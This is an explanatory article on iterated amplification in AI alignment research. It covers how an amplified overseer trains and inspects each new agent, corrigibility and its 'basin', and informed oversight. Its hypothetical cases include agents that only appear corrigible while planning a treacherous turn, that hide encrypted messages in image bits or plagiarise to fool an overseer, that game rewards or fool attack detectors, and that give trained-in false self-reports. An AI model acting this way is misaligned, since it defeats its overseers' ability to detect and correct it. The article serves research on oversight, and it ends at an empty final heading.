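# Amplified Overseers as Flaw Detectors in Iterated Amplification

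## Iterated amplification and the overseer's two jobs

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot judge for themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in posts and papers between 2016 and 2018. A person works on a hard problem with the help of many copies of an AI agent. The group's answers are then used to train a new agent that works much faster than the group, and copies of this agent help the person with even harder problems. The hope is that repeating this process enough times will produce an agent that is far more capable than any person but still does what people want.

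Iterated amplification is meant for tasks where useful feedback is hard to get. A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, such as a label, a reward or a demonstration to copy. In Go, a computer can calculate the signal because the rules determine who won. For labelling photographs, a person can provide it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the evidence to tell whether an agent is doing them well. Waiting for results, such as several years of economic growth, gives feedback too slowly to learn from. Developers often use a measurable proxy instead, but optimising hard for a proxy tends to make it a worse measure of what they want. For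 example, an agent that maximises user satisfaction scores may manipulate the users who give them.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the same problem as a trade-off. An agent trained to copy people stays close to known human behaviour, but also close to human ability. An agent trained to maximise a broad measure of success can exceed human ability, but then even a small gap between that measure and what people want could be disastrous.

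### The loop

Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still break it into parts and do the smallest ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses network defence as its example. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these might interact, and can tell whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

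Write H for the person and A(n) for the agent after n rounds. Amplify(H, A(n)) is H working with many copies of A(n): H poses subquestions, the copies answer them, and H combines the answers. Distill is a training process that turns this slow group into one fast agent that approximates it. The whole scheme is then

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

Armstrong (2018) points out in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that the same human, H, takes part every time A(n+1) replaces A(n). H gets better help each time but never gets any smarter.

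Suppose the task is to find out whether a 400,000-line program ever sends customers' passwords outside the company. H can carefully check one function of about 50 lines, and A(0) has learned to do the same from H's reviews.

In the first round, H receives a file of 20 functions, about 1,000 lines, and gives one function to each of 20 copies of A(0), asking what the function does with any password it receives. One copy reports that the login function writes the full request, including the password, to a debug log. Another reports that an error handler uploads the debug log to an outside service. Neither function leaks a password by itself, but H, who has read little more than the 20 answers, connects the two reports and marks the file as unsafe. Thousands of reviews like this one serve as training data for A(1), which reviews a whole file in one pass.

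In the second round, H receives a module of 20 files, about 20,000 lines in total. Copies of A(1) review the individual files, while H checks the data that one file writes and another reads. Training on these reviews produces A(2), which can review a whole module. A third round would cover all 20 modules without anyone having read the whole program.

Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the final agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. In the example, A(1) stands in for 21 people (H and 20 helpers), A(2) for 421 and A(3) for 8,421. H could hardly do all the reviews personally, so their implementation also trains a model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. They expect learning to predict H to need much less data than learning the whole task.

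Accounts differ on how capable the agent is at the start. Cotra's summary begins with an A(0) that H has already trained to nearly human level, which one reader called misleading. In the 2018 paper, the agent begins by answering at random, so H ignores its help and the agent effectively learns from H alone in the first round.

The distilled agent need not work the way the team did. Training uses only the team's answers, not the division of labour that produced them, so A(2) may learn shortcuts that treat a module as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. But it also makes the result harder to check, because H ran the group and knows at least in outline how it reached a verdict on a module, while nobody knows this about A(2).

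### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind made public in October 2017, learned by a similar loop, and Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called it a proof of concept for the strategy. Its neural network looks at a board, suggests moves and estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, following the more promising lines of play, and finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. This search corresponds to amplification. Training, which corresponds to distillation, then adjusts the network so that it suggests the better move straight away. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the training target keeps improving as the network does.

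Iterated amplification lacks the check that AlphaGo Zero gets from the result of each game. Every simulated game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play at random, and the result corrects the network's estimates of who is ahead. A code review has no final score, so if H and the copies of A(1) misjudge a module, A(2) learns to give the same wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the objective exists only implicitly, in how the person coordinates the copies. OpenAI says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one from scratch. When a reader raised the point under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that the Go program is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

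So the analogy with Go explains well how ability might grow from round to round, but it is a poor account of how errors get caught. Many errors in Go are caught by the rules, whereas iterated amplification relies on the overseer to catch errors.

### Training the new agent and inspecting it

In this scheme, the overseer of the next agent, A(n+1), is the amplified system, which consists of H and the copies of A(n). Its two jobs are to supply the training signal and to find flaws in the agent that the signal produces. A flaw is any disposition that the overseer would want to correct if it knew about it.

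The overseer can provide the training signal by producing answers for A(n+1) to copy or by scoring the answers that A(n+1) gives. A commenter on Cotra's summary called the overseer passive in the first case and active in the second, and reasonably questioned whether a passive template for imitation should be called an overseer at all. Both kinds of signal cover the agent's answers to questions that come up in training, and a flaw may not show in those answers. Suppose that every training file with a certain vendor's copyright notice happened to be clean, and that A(2) learned to approve any such file without examining it. Its verdicts on those files would all match the overseer's, so neither copying nor scoring verdicts would reveal the flaw. To find it, the overseer has to ask A(2) why it approved a file and check the explanation, or construct a file that has both the notice and a leak.

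H could not do this alone. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a retrospective by a critic who considers the amplification algorithms a dead end, gives two reasons why a human cannot vet an AI's plans. The plans are expressed in the system's own model of the world, which a person may be unable to read, and there would probably be billions or trillions of them to evaluate. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu (2018) answers that H looks at some aspects of the new agent's reasoning, while the trusted assistants from the previous round do most of the inspection. Zhu also says that A(n+1) should be stronger than A(n) but much weaker than Amplify(H, A(n)), so that each round gains more ability in amplification than it loses in distillation. The inspection relies on this ordering. A(2), for example, is inspected by H and many copies of A(1) with plenty of time. This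 gives the overseer an advantage in ability, but does not by itself let it see how A(2) reasons.

Many readers have overlooked the overseer's job of inspecting and taken the scheme to be only repeated imitation that copies the group, enlarges it and copies it again. Another commenter on Cotra's summary showed the appeal of this reading with an example in which A(0) does nothing and each group is one person with two copies of the previous system. A(1) then imitates one person, A(2) imitates three, and A(n) imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. The commenter reasoned that if imitating people is safe, so is the result.

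The count is right, but the conclusion holds only if the imitation is very good. Zhu accepts the objection that copying loses small details, which might be tolerable once but alarming after a hundred rounds. In Zhu's account, imitation gets the new agent started. Most of the assurance of safety is supposed to come from the overseer, which rewards the agent across a wide range of tasks, requires it to answer questions about its own reasoning, punishes subversive reasoning, and has "red teams" invent situations that would tempt the agent to misbehave. Zhu lists the view that safety comes from imitation alone as a common misconception, and reports that Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views.

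Training an agent on the overseer's scores creates a danger that pure imitation mostly avoids, because the agent is pushed to find whatever scores well, including things that only look good to the overseer. The commenter who trusted the imitation version thought the reward version was unsafe largely for this reason. Christiano's scheme uses rewards despite this pressure and relies on inspection to contain it, so the quality of the inspection matters much more than it would in a scheme based on imitation.

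### What the overseer hopes to find: corrigibility

The overseer checks for failures of corrigibility as well as wrong answers. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its builders work out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about what the AI does, make better decisions and clarify their preferences, and keep effective control of their resources. The system should also help ensure that it continues to do all of this.

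Letting people switch an agent off is only a small part of corrigibility as Christiano defines it, although other writers had often discussed corrigibility in terms of narrow behaviours, above all this one. The A(2) that approves a vendor's files unexamined may stop the moment H presses the off-switch, but H has no reason to press it because H doesn't know the files went unexamined. A corrigible A(2) would tell H, or at least help H find out.

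Christiano's agents are "act-based", meaning that they act on what the overseer wants in the short term. Among other things, the overseer wants the agent to be corrigible, so Christiano proposes no special machinery for corrigibility. Such an agent shuts down when told to and avoids deception because the overseer prefers that it do so. Christiano argues that an agent needs only a rough model of people to predict that they object to being misled, and that more capable agents should find this prediction easier. *Corrigibility* also claims that an agent which is corrigible enough will tend to become more so, an idea known as the basin of corrigibility.

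The scheme therefore tries to pass corrigibility from A(n) to A(n+1), rather than a full set of human values. Zhu explains this choice with a chain of delegation. If a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on a hundred times, the last one is likely to have a badly distorted idea of the original aim. Assistants that are extremely cautious about whether they have understood, and ask when unsure, have a chance to correct these distortions along the way.

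The overseer still has to inspect the agent. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility can itself fail to be robust, so it cannot adequately protect against robustness failures. An agent might be candid on every question in training but not on an unfamiliar one. The overseer therefore also has to check whether the agent is helpful in reporting flaws.

### From the first posts to the 2018 paper

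Christiano posed the problem of amplification in October 2016, asking how to use many copies of a weak policy and a lot of time to build a better one. By March 2017 he had combined amplification with reward learning and training for robustness, with a separate agent at each stage overseeing its successor. His posts on corrigibility and AlphaGo Zero followed in June and October of that year.

Cotra's summary named the scheme IDA and included a few lines of pseudocode, and it may have encouraged the imitation-only reading. It introduces the method through AlphaGo Zero and describes the new agent's task as quickly reproducing the amplified system's results. Armstrong based his criticisms mainly on this summary, and a commenter replied that it was unfortunate that Cotra had left out corrigibility, which is central to how the scheme is meant to achieve alignment.

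OpenAI announced the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei on 22 October 2018. A week later, Christiano (2018) began collecting the earlier posts into one sequence, *Iterated Amplification*. The paper's training procedure runs four processes in parallel: recording how H breaks questions down, training a model to predict H, generating answers with that model and copies of the agent, and training the agent on those answers. The experiments used five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. Since none of the four processes inspects the agent, the experiments tested the overseer only as a source of training signal.

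## The safety argument step by step

Christiano's case for relying on the overseer's inspection is an informal argument that has not yet been confirmed. It starts from a claim about how corrigible agents treat their own mistakes.

### The basin of corrigibility

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to protect that goal, because it will get more of what it wants now if it keeps wanting it. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that a partly learned goal often gives an AI an incentive to avoid the training updates that would correct that goal. For the same reason, an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will tend to build successors that share the distortion, and each imperfect copy can make the distortion worse.

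Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that one sort of agent avoids this problem. An agent that tries to do what its overseer prefers may have only a rough idea of those preferences, but it can still be almost certain that the overseer would want that idea improved. So it asks questions, accepts corrections and tries to build successors that understand the overseer better than it does.

Suppose the code-reviewing agent A(1) wrongly believes that H doesn't care about leaked passwords from test accounts. If its goal is to flag leaks of real customers' passwords, it has no reason to mention this to H, and some reason to make sure that A(2) ignores test accounts too. If its goal is instead to review code as H would want, it tells H that it skipped 14 test accounts, H replies that those matter too, and A(1) corrects its mistake.

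Christiano calls this a basin because agents that start out slightly wrong drift towards the same acceptable place, so developers only have to get close enough. He contrasts walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes push a stray walker back. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the drift to extreme caution. Someone who is very worried about getting things wrong will want to learn new ways things go wrong, and what they learn makes them more cautious still.

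Some invented numbers make the claim more exact. Let e(n) be the distance between what A(n) thinks H wants and what H does want, and suppose the basin reaches out to a distance of 10. Inside the basin, the agent's openness to correction halves the error each round, while training the next agent adds at most 3. Then

e(n+1) ≤ e(n)/2 + 3

An agent that starts with an error of 8 has successors with errors of at most 7, 6.5 and 6.25, and this upper bound approaches 6. The error never disappears, but it stays within the basin. If one round of training added 9 instead of 3, an agent with an error of 6 would have a successor with an error of 12, which is outside the basin, where nothing halves the error any more.

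A cooperative agent can be outside the basin. It might share the overseer's long-term values and defer only because deferring serves them. Christiano thinks this kind of corrigibility is fragile, since a slight difference in values would make the agent and the overseer adversaries. In comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020), he split his own, simpler hope into three claims. If the overseer wants a corrigible agent, an agent trying to do what the overseer wants will try to be corrigible. If corrigibility is easy, the agent will probably succeed. And corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

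Nobody has shown that the basin exists, or how wide it is. Christiano described his account as a simplification and "not at all formal". He accepted that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin, so the task is to design agents whose likely errors keep them inside it. Zhu's FAQ lists among the open problems proving that the basin exists and that machine-learning systems past some low threshold would land and stay in it. It adds that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the programme if corrigibility turned out not to be robust.

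### The argument as an induction

The basin describes one agent and its tendencies. The safety argument has to cover a whole series of agents, and Christiano treats good behaviour as an inductive invariant, meaning a property that each round passes on to the next. Written out in full, with more steps than he usually gives, the argument has four premises:

1. Start: the first agent, A(0), is corrigible.
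2. Amplification: if A(n) is corrigible, then so is Amplify(H, A(n)), the group formed by H and many copies of A(n).
3. Detection: if Amplify(H, A(n)) is corrigible, it detects every serious flaw in A(n+1) before A(n+1) becomes part of the next overseer.
4. Correction: the overseer removes every serious flaw that it detects.

It follows that A(n+1) is corrigible, and by repeating the reasoning, so is every later agent.

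A flaw is serious if it would put the agent outside the basin. The overseer can miss A(1)'s mistake about test accounts, which leaves A(1) inside the basin, because A(1) will help to correct it later. Without a basin, the overseer would have to find every flaw, since any of them could persist and grow. A wide basin therefore makes the overseer's job much easier.

The amplification premise is not obvious, because a group of well-meaning agents can still do something that none of them would endorse. In Zhu's example, a team wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents sets the subgoal of increasing views, and another group, which does not know what the views are for, achieves it by counting each view three times. Christiano agrees that combining good agents does not guarantee a good system. He argues that bad behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures, and hopes to combine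 agents without adding any. Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, notes that the approach also depends on people already having a notion of corrigibility, which amplification then has to preserve.

Once the overseer knows about a flaw, developers can retrain the agent or discard it and try something else. It also matters how early the overseer finds the flaw. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considers a version of the scheme in which the amplified system regularly inspects the model it is training. Hubinger argues that the inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the evidence.

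Two of the four main open problems in Zhu's FAQ concern detecting flaws. One is how to make oversight reliable enough to stop subversive agents from forming during distillation, and the other is how to extract useful information from a machine-learning system's internal reasoning. In 2018, Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if someone persuaded him that either reliability or informed oversight was impossible. Informed oversight means oversight by someone who knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

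### Why the basin cannot replace detection

Even if corrigible agents want corrigible successors, the argument still depends on the detection premise, because A(n) does not write A(n+1)'s motives. A training process adjusts A(n+1) until its answers score well, and many dispositions can produce the same good answers. The corrigibility of A(n) can influence the result only through what the overseer rewards, penalises and notices. Copies of A(n) that want an honest successor may still end up with a dishonest one if they cannot tell the two apart.

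A reader of *Corrigibility* similarly could not see why training one system to imitate another would make it corrigible, because imitation determines the training signal but not the aim the trained model ends up with. The reader found the idea easier to accept if the overseer was powerful enough to also check the aim, but added that tools for seeing inside models must then be an extremely important part of the scheme.

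Asking the new agent to report its own flaws does not avoid the problem. Questioning would expose the A(2) that approves one vendor's files without examining them, provided that it answered honestly. But if training has also taught A(2) to describe every approved file as examined, its self-reports are flawed too and will not reveal the problem. This illustrates Christiano's concession that learned corrigibility cannot adequately protect against failures of reliability. His argument that agents can easily predict an overseer's objections applies mostly to situations like those in training. For other situations he looked to adversarial training, a deliberate search for inputs that make the agent misbehave, which is another form of detection.

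A similar gap appears in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. An agent that does only what its supervisor would approve of cannot consult the real supervisor about every thought, so it has to consult a learned substitute. The post leaves open what happens when the substitute is wrong. If the substitute wrongly predicts that the supervisor would not want to hear about something, the agent will not raise it, and someone else has to notice it.

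### Two steps forward, one step back

The argument therefore needs a good detector. The main reason to expect one is that the overseer should be more capable than the agent it inspects. Zhu's FAQ describes each round as two steps forward (amplification) and one step back (distillation). If A(n) has ability 10, the amplified overseer might have 30 and the new agent 20. The new agent is twice as capable as any single copy of A(n) in the overseer, but the overseer as a whole is still much more capable than the new agent and should recognise any subversive plan the agent makes.

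In Nguyen's general form, an agent of ability X becomes an overseer of ability X + a, which trains an agent of ability X + a − d. In the example, X is 10, a is 20 and d is 10. Each round produces a more capable agent only if a is greater than d, and the overseer is more capable than the agent it trains only if d is greater than zero.

The overseer's lead over the trainee is exactly d, the ability that distillation loses. Developers will want to make distillation more efficient because they paid for the ability it loses, but each improvement also shrinks the overseer's lead. Hubinger notes that a model can even become stronger than the system it learned to imitate if it finds a much more compact way of doing the same work, and that some compression of this kind is necessary for the method to compete with other ways of training AI. In the example, a trainee that reached 32 would have surpassed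 the overseer of 30 that taught it everything.

Whether the overseer's lead lasts also depends on how ability grows from round to round. Suppose a model starts with an ability of 10, and in each round amplification adds 20 points and distillation removes 10. The overseers score 30, 40 and 50, and their trainees score 20, 30 and 40. The lead stays at 10 points, but the ratio of the overseer's ability to the trainee's falls from 1.5 to 1.25. If amplification instead triples ability and distillation loses a third of the result, the overseers score 30, 60 and 120, their trainees score 20, 40 and 80, and the ratio stays at 1.5. Both sequences fit the phrase "two steps forward, one step back". It is impossible to tell which one keeps inspection equally easy without knowing what a point of ability means.

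Ability doesn't lie on one scale, so all of these numbers are simplifications. In 2017, Christiano described levels of ability as only partly ordered, meaning that in a typical pair of systems, neither is better at everything. Suppose the overseer scores 30 both at spotting disguised code and at explaining what code does. A trainee that scores 35 at the first and 5 at the second averages 20, as planned, but it is better than the overseer at spotting disguised code, which would help it hide a leak. Working through small pieces may also be a poor way to match abilities that are hard to break into parts, such as those learned from subtle patterns across a whole module.

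An overseer that is better than the model at every task might still fail to find the model's flaws, because hiding something can be easier than finding it. Hubinger thinks the balance probably depends on what tools the overseer has for seeing inside the model. Nguyen writes that the argument requires many weak systems working together to be able to oversee a strong one. The scores of 10, 30 and 20 do not establish this, because they measure how well the group performs tasks and are used as a proxy for how well it inspects.

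The sequence A(0), A(1), A(2) gives each trainee an inspector built from an earlier agent. Christiano expected that a workable version would instead train a single agent continuously and use it in its own overseer, as the 2018 paper later did. He warned that such an agent might manipulate its own reward, and that the manipulated reward might then favour more manipulation. Old versions of the agent could occasionally serve as inspectors, which would partly restore the original sequence.

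### A basin of seeming corrigible

The detector also has to work on agents that are trying to pass its checks. In the comments on Zhu's FAQ, one reader accepted that there might be a broad basin but suspected that agents in it would only seem corrigible. They would cooperate until they could carry out a treacherous turn, a sudden move against the overseer by an agent that has behaved well for strategic reasons.

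The commenter imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on imitating a corrigible agent exactly, and the other 1% on working out whether and how to turn against its overseers. This agent would accept corrections and answer questions politely, and it might get better at both with each round, because better imitation earns more reward. The commenter thought that only a complete understanding of the agent's internal reasoning would expose the hidden 1%, and that no existing method came close to providing that understanding.

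Christiano replied that an agent waiting to turn is already outside the basin, so it is not evidence about whether the basin is broad. Breadth was supposed to mean that small losses of quality do no lasting harm, and that only a distinct event, such as learning to plan a treacherous turn, can take an agent out of it. The remaining question is whether overseers can find such events. He did not accept that they would need to understand everything about the agent. Training keeps only what improves behaviour in training, so any machinery for treachery has to be closely connected to machinery that does useful work. He thought this would give overseers something to look for.

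The reply successfully defends the basin, but the defense depends entirely on the detector. The commenter had already granted that things might be fine if the overseer could reliably detect uncooperative reasoning, so the two disagreed mostly about how hard detection is. The objection still matters because it shows that growing openness and helpfulness in successive agents does not prove they are in the basin. Agents that only seem corrigible would improve in the same way.

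Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, doubts that training would produce real corrigibility. He grants that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core, but thinks deference is unnatural for a mind and so hard to learn from labelled examples. One commenter compared this to training a model to believe that 51 is prime while remaining good at arithmetic. The false belief conflicts with the model's other knowledge, and deference might conflict with competent planning in the same way. Yudkowsky also worries that a system that seemed corrigible when it was less capable than people might behave in extreme ways once it is smarter and reconsiders the same principle.

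Christiano's answer in *Corrigibility* is that supervising the agent's individual reasoning steps would build corrigibility into how it thinks, so it would not be an explicit principle that the agent could later reconsider. He has also said that his approach requires the agent to behave corrigibly on all inputs and does not rely on corrigibility carrying over from one situation to another. He asks how much larger a model must be to meet this extra requirement, which is a clearer question than whether deference is natural. But the requirement sets a very high standard for the detector, which must provide assurance about the agent's behavior on inputs that nobody has tried.

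### Whether the first agent is already dangerous

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the induction never gets started. In a 2017 exchange, he argued that a large enough learned system will contain optimisers with aims that nobody chose, just as evolution produced human minds that do not care about spreading genes. In his view, once the system contains a hostile superintelligence, it is too late for even clever checks on its outputs to help.

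Christiano agreed that this would be true of people facing an arbitrarily powerful black box, but he said they never have to face one. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training changes a model a little at a time, so the gap between the smartest system they trust and the one they are training stays small. He added that this does not make the problem easy, but that pessimists had failed to take it into account.

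In Nguyen's terms, the gap between the trusted agent and the trainee is a − d. With a at 20 and d at 19, an overseer of strength 30 trains an agent of strength 11, which is barely stronger than the strength-10 copies inspecting it. The drawback is that smaller gaps require more rounds. Going from 10 to 100 takes nine rounds in steps of 10 and ninety in steps of 1, and the detection premise has to hold in every round.

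Small steps do not help with the first agent, which has no trusted predecessor. Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the 2018 paper, guessed that Yudkowsky would respond that a learner able to produce any aligned agent, even a dim one, must be so powerful that it already risks forming hostile optimisers inside. Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2018. He said an AI would need to be very capable to imitate even a person of below-average intelligence for a day, closely enough to preserve their good intentions, because imitating someone exactly is harder than performing as well as they do. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible, and said he was not relying on it. He argued that imperfect copies could be much less competent than the original without being malign, provided that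 oversight and reliability worked.

The first agent would be weaker than a human and similar in kind to AI systems that already existed. He therefore challenged critics who thought the first step impossible to say either that such systems could not be aligned or that they could not take part in amplification. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky would say they could not take part, on the grounds that neural networks of the time could not help much with human tasks and that the additions that would make them useful, such as memory and planning, would also make them dangerous.

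The claim that available systems are too weak to help looks less plausible now than it once did. A reader of the 2026 retrospective doubted that amplification would stall at a low level, pointing out that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had solved an open problem from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Models like this can take part in amplification, but they are far from the weak, limited first agent Christiano had in mind, so their success doesn't show that the first agent would be safe.

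Zhu's FAQ suggests limiting the first agent, for example by restricting how long it can reflect, so that it cannot do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognise. This is the detection premise in its most demanding form, because H has to inspect A(0) without any trusted assistants. A developer could make this inspection easier by starting with a small model, but H would then have less help in the early rounds, and the system would need more rounds before it could do anything that people cannot.

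## Why a smarter overseer can still miss what the agent knows

Starting with a small model and moving in short steps may keep the overseer more capable than the agent it inspects, but the overseer may still lack a fact that makes an action bad. Informed oversight would solve this problem by giving the overseer everything relevant that the agent knows. Christiano considers it necessary both for rewarding an agent correctly and for finding inputs that make it misbehave.

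### Rewards and predictable mistakes

The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from a more capable overseer B. B wants A to do its best to maximise U(y), the action's true value to B. In iterated amplification, A is the new agent A(n+1), B is the amplified system Amplify(H, A(n)), and y might be a verdict on a module of code.

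Write E_A for what A expects, given everything it knows. The reward that A expects for an action is then

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] + E_A[B(y) − U(y)]

Here E_A[U(y)] is the value A expects the action to have, and E_A[B(y) − U(y)] is the amount by which A expects B to overrate it. If B's estimate uses everything A knows, A cannot predict B's mistakes, so the expected overrating is zero for every action. The action that earns the most reward is then also the one A thinks is best. This holds even if B is sometimes badly wrong, as long as A cannot predict when. But if A knows of an action that B overrates, training rewards A for choosing it.

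An overseer needs more than a good average record. One that misjudges only one kind of action in a thousand looks very accurate on a random sample, but an agent that knows which kind can choose it every time.

Christiano argued that an agent can know things its overseer doesn't because the two acquire knowledge differently. He was answering a reader who objected that the overseer in iterated amplification sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Training adjusts the agent's parameters over many examples and keeps whatever reasoning leads to good actions, without anyone writing that reasoning down. The overseer can look at the same examples, but it has to find the patterns by an explicit procedure, which isn't guaranteed to find all of them. For example, A(2) might learn from thousands of modules that a certain odd spacing tends to accompany a leak, while H and the copies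 of A(1) could read all those modules without ever asking about the spacing.

The overseer needs to know what the agent knows, but it doesn't need to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. He thinks it probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though running it is much easier than finding a good line by hand.

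### Copies and hidden messages

Christiano first illustrated the problem with an agent that is supposed to create original art but can plagiarise instead. Suppose the agent writes stories and has access to 10 million obscure ones. It can plagiarise by reading one story and changing the names, but the overseer has to find that story to catch it. An overseer that can read 1,000 times as much as the agent can check 1,000 stories, which gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one.

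If the overseer would give the agent's own story 6 points, an undetected copy 9 and a detected copy 0, copying earns 8.999 points on average. Even if the overseer writes better than anyone in the library, that doesn't help it find the source. A good search index would help, at least until the agent learned to paraphrase more heavily, and so might a penalty large enough to deter copying despite the tiny chance of detection. Greater general ability won't be enough, because copying takes so much less work than finding the source, and an overseer made up of H and 20 helpers has nothing like a ten-million-fold advantage.

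The agent can also hide something in its output that only it knows about. In one of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million brightness values. Changing the last binary digit of each makes no visible difference, so those digits can hold 125,000 characters of text. If the agent encrypts the text first, the digits look like ordinary camera noise. An overseer without the key can't tell this picture from a clean one, so it has to give both the same score. It either rewards the picture with the hidden message or fails to reward the clean one.

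Some cases that look similar are much easier. Arbital also describes an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle with many possible solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions don't match the agent's entries, so it can't tell whether those entries lead to a solution. The agent can prove that they do by showing its full solution, and the overseer can withhold the reward until it does. A reply to the Arbital entry points out that there is no short proof that a cat picture is clean. The key is a short proof that a picture is bad, but an agent that wants a high score has no reason to reveal it. Similarly, naming the source proves that a story is plagiarized, but it is hard to prove that a story has no source. According to the reply, realistic cases will probably involve many arguments on both sides, so the practical problem is getting the agent to reveal the arguments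 against its own action.

### X and only X

In 2018, Yudkowsky described a similar asymmetry as the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily test for a property X, but they want an output made for X alone, with no harmful extras. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can run it on thousands of scrambled cubes, check that it solves them and count the moves. The program could pass all of those tests even if it also manipulated the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Developers could test for phone signals once someone had thought of it, but nobody knows how to write a simple score for the absence of hidden extras of any kind.

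Yudkowsky also worried about competition. A careless team can immediately train on the test for X, while a careful team first has to solve new basic problems. He thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this general sort would add two years to a careful team's work.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its outputs would have only the properties of that person's outputs. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the outputs of an imitation just good enough to fool a human judge could still have harmful properties that the judge can't detect. Since Christiano wasn't relying on perfect imitation, he needed informed oversight and reliability.

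Informed oversight would let the overseer recognise that an agent had chosen an action for its harmful side effect. Christiano hoped to achieve this with a smarter overseer that also had suitable insight into the agent's thinking. Reliability concerns actions the agent has not yet taken. It means finding the situations in which the agent is likely to behave badly, proving there are none, or understanding the agent well enough to see why it won't. In Yudkowsky's example, informed oversight would expose the transmitter in a program the agent had just written. Reliability would deal with an agent that wrote clean programs throughout training but would add a transmitter to any program meant for a bank.

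Christiano thought his approach was doomed if either problem proved impossible to solve. He called both hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. Solving either one also requires an overseer smarter than the agent, which has to come from amplification. Yudkowsky doubted that a large group of limited agents would inherit its members' good intentions.

### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

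The simplest remedy, which a reader suggested to Christiano, is to give a low score to any action the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano replied that almost any action has many consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't, and that the overseer can't rule out consequences it has missed.

A strict version of the rule would also waste much of what the agent knows. Suppose an agent defending a computer network learns that a measure works, for reasons too complicated for its overseer to follow. The overseer rejects the measure, and a rival developer who rewards its agent for results gets the better defence. Further amplification may not help, because by the time the overseer understands this measure, the agent will have found more complicated ones.

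Rewarding an agent for results can also go wrong. If it earns a high score whenever no attack seems to have happened, it gains as much from fooling the attack detector as from stopping attacks. The same reader noted that this problem can arise without any AI. Someone who tries many defences and keeps whichever leads to the fewest alarms may end up with one that disables the alarm. Christiano accepted that an overseer can't do without reasoning from past results, since "things like this have worked before" is often the best argument available.

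### Paying the agent to explain itself

Christiano also considered having the agent produce an explanation with each action. The overseer would reward the agent for the quality of the action plus the amount of relevant information in the explanation. This works for the Sudoku puzzle, where showing its solution can only increase the agent's reward. The method has a problem when an honest explanation lowers the score for the action.

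Let the overseer in the plagiarism example pay w points for each unit of information, and ignore the tiny chance that it finds the source unaided. A confession of copying contains 5 units, and comments on an original story contain 1. The agent's options are then worth:

| What the agent does | Points for the story | Points for the explanation | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
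| Copies and says nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies and confesses | 0 | 5w | 5 | 10 |
| Writes an original story | 6 | w | 7 | 8 |

If the overseer gives only a small reward for information, the agent copies a story and keeps quiet. With a larger reward, the agent copies a story so that it has something to confess. The agent switches at w = 1.8, and with these numbers no value of w makes writing an original story its best choice. With other numbers, such as 8.5 points for an original story, some range of w would work, but the overseer would have to know roughly where that range was.

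Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposes a way around this conflict. The overseer scores each action before reading the accompanying explanation, but it remembers all earlier explanations and rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time the agent copies a story and admits it, it gets 9 points for the story plus the full reward for the admission. The overseer then knows the trick and gives later copies low scores. Because each action is a separate training episode, the agent has no reason to hide the copying to protect future rewards.

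The overseer must be able to learn something general from each explanation. "I copied this from an 1890s magazine archive" is useful because the overseer can search the archive from then on. "The key to this picture is 7319" doesn't help with the next picture, which will have a different key. Saunders acknowledges that the proposal fails for deceptions that the agent can't explain in a general way. He also notes that an agent may learn a deception before it learns to explain it, and that until it does, it is misaligned and the overseer can't tell. This is a serious weakness in iterated amplification if the agent becomes part of the next overseer before it learns to explain the deception. The proposal also makes training harder, since the agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation.

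### Sharing weights and reading internal activity

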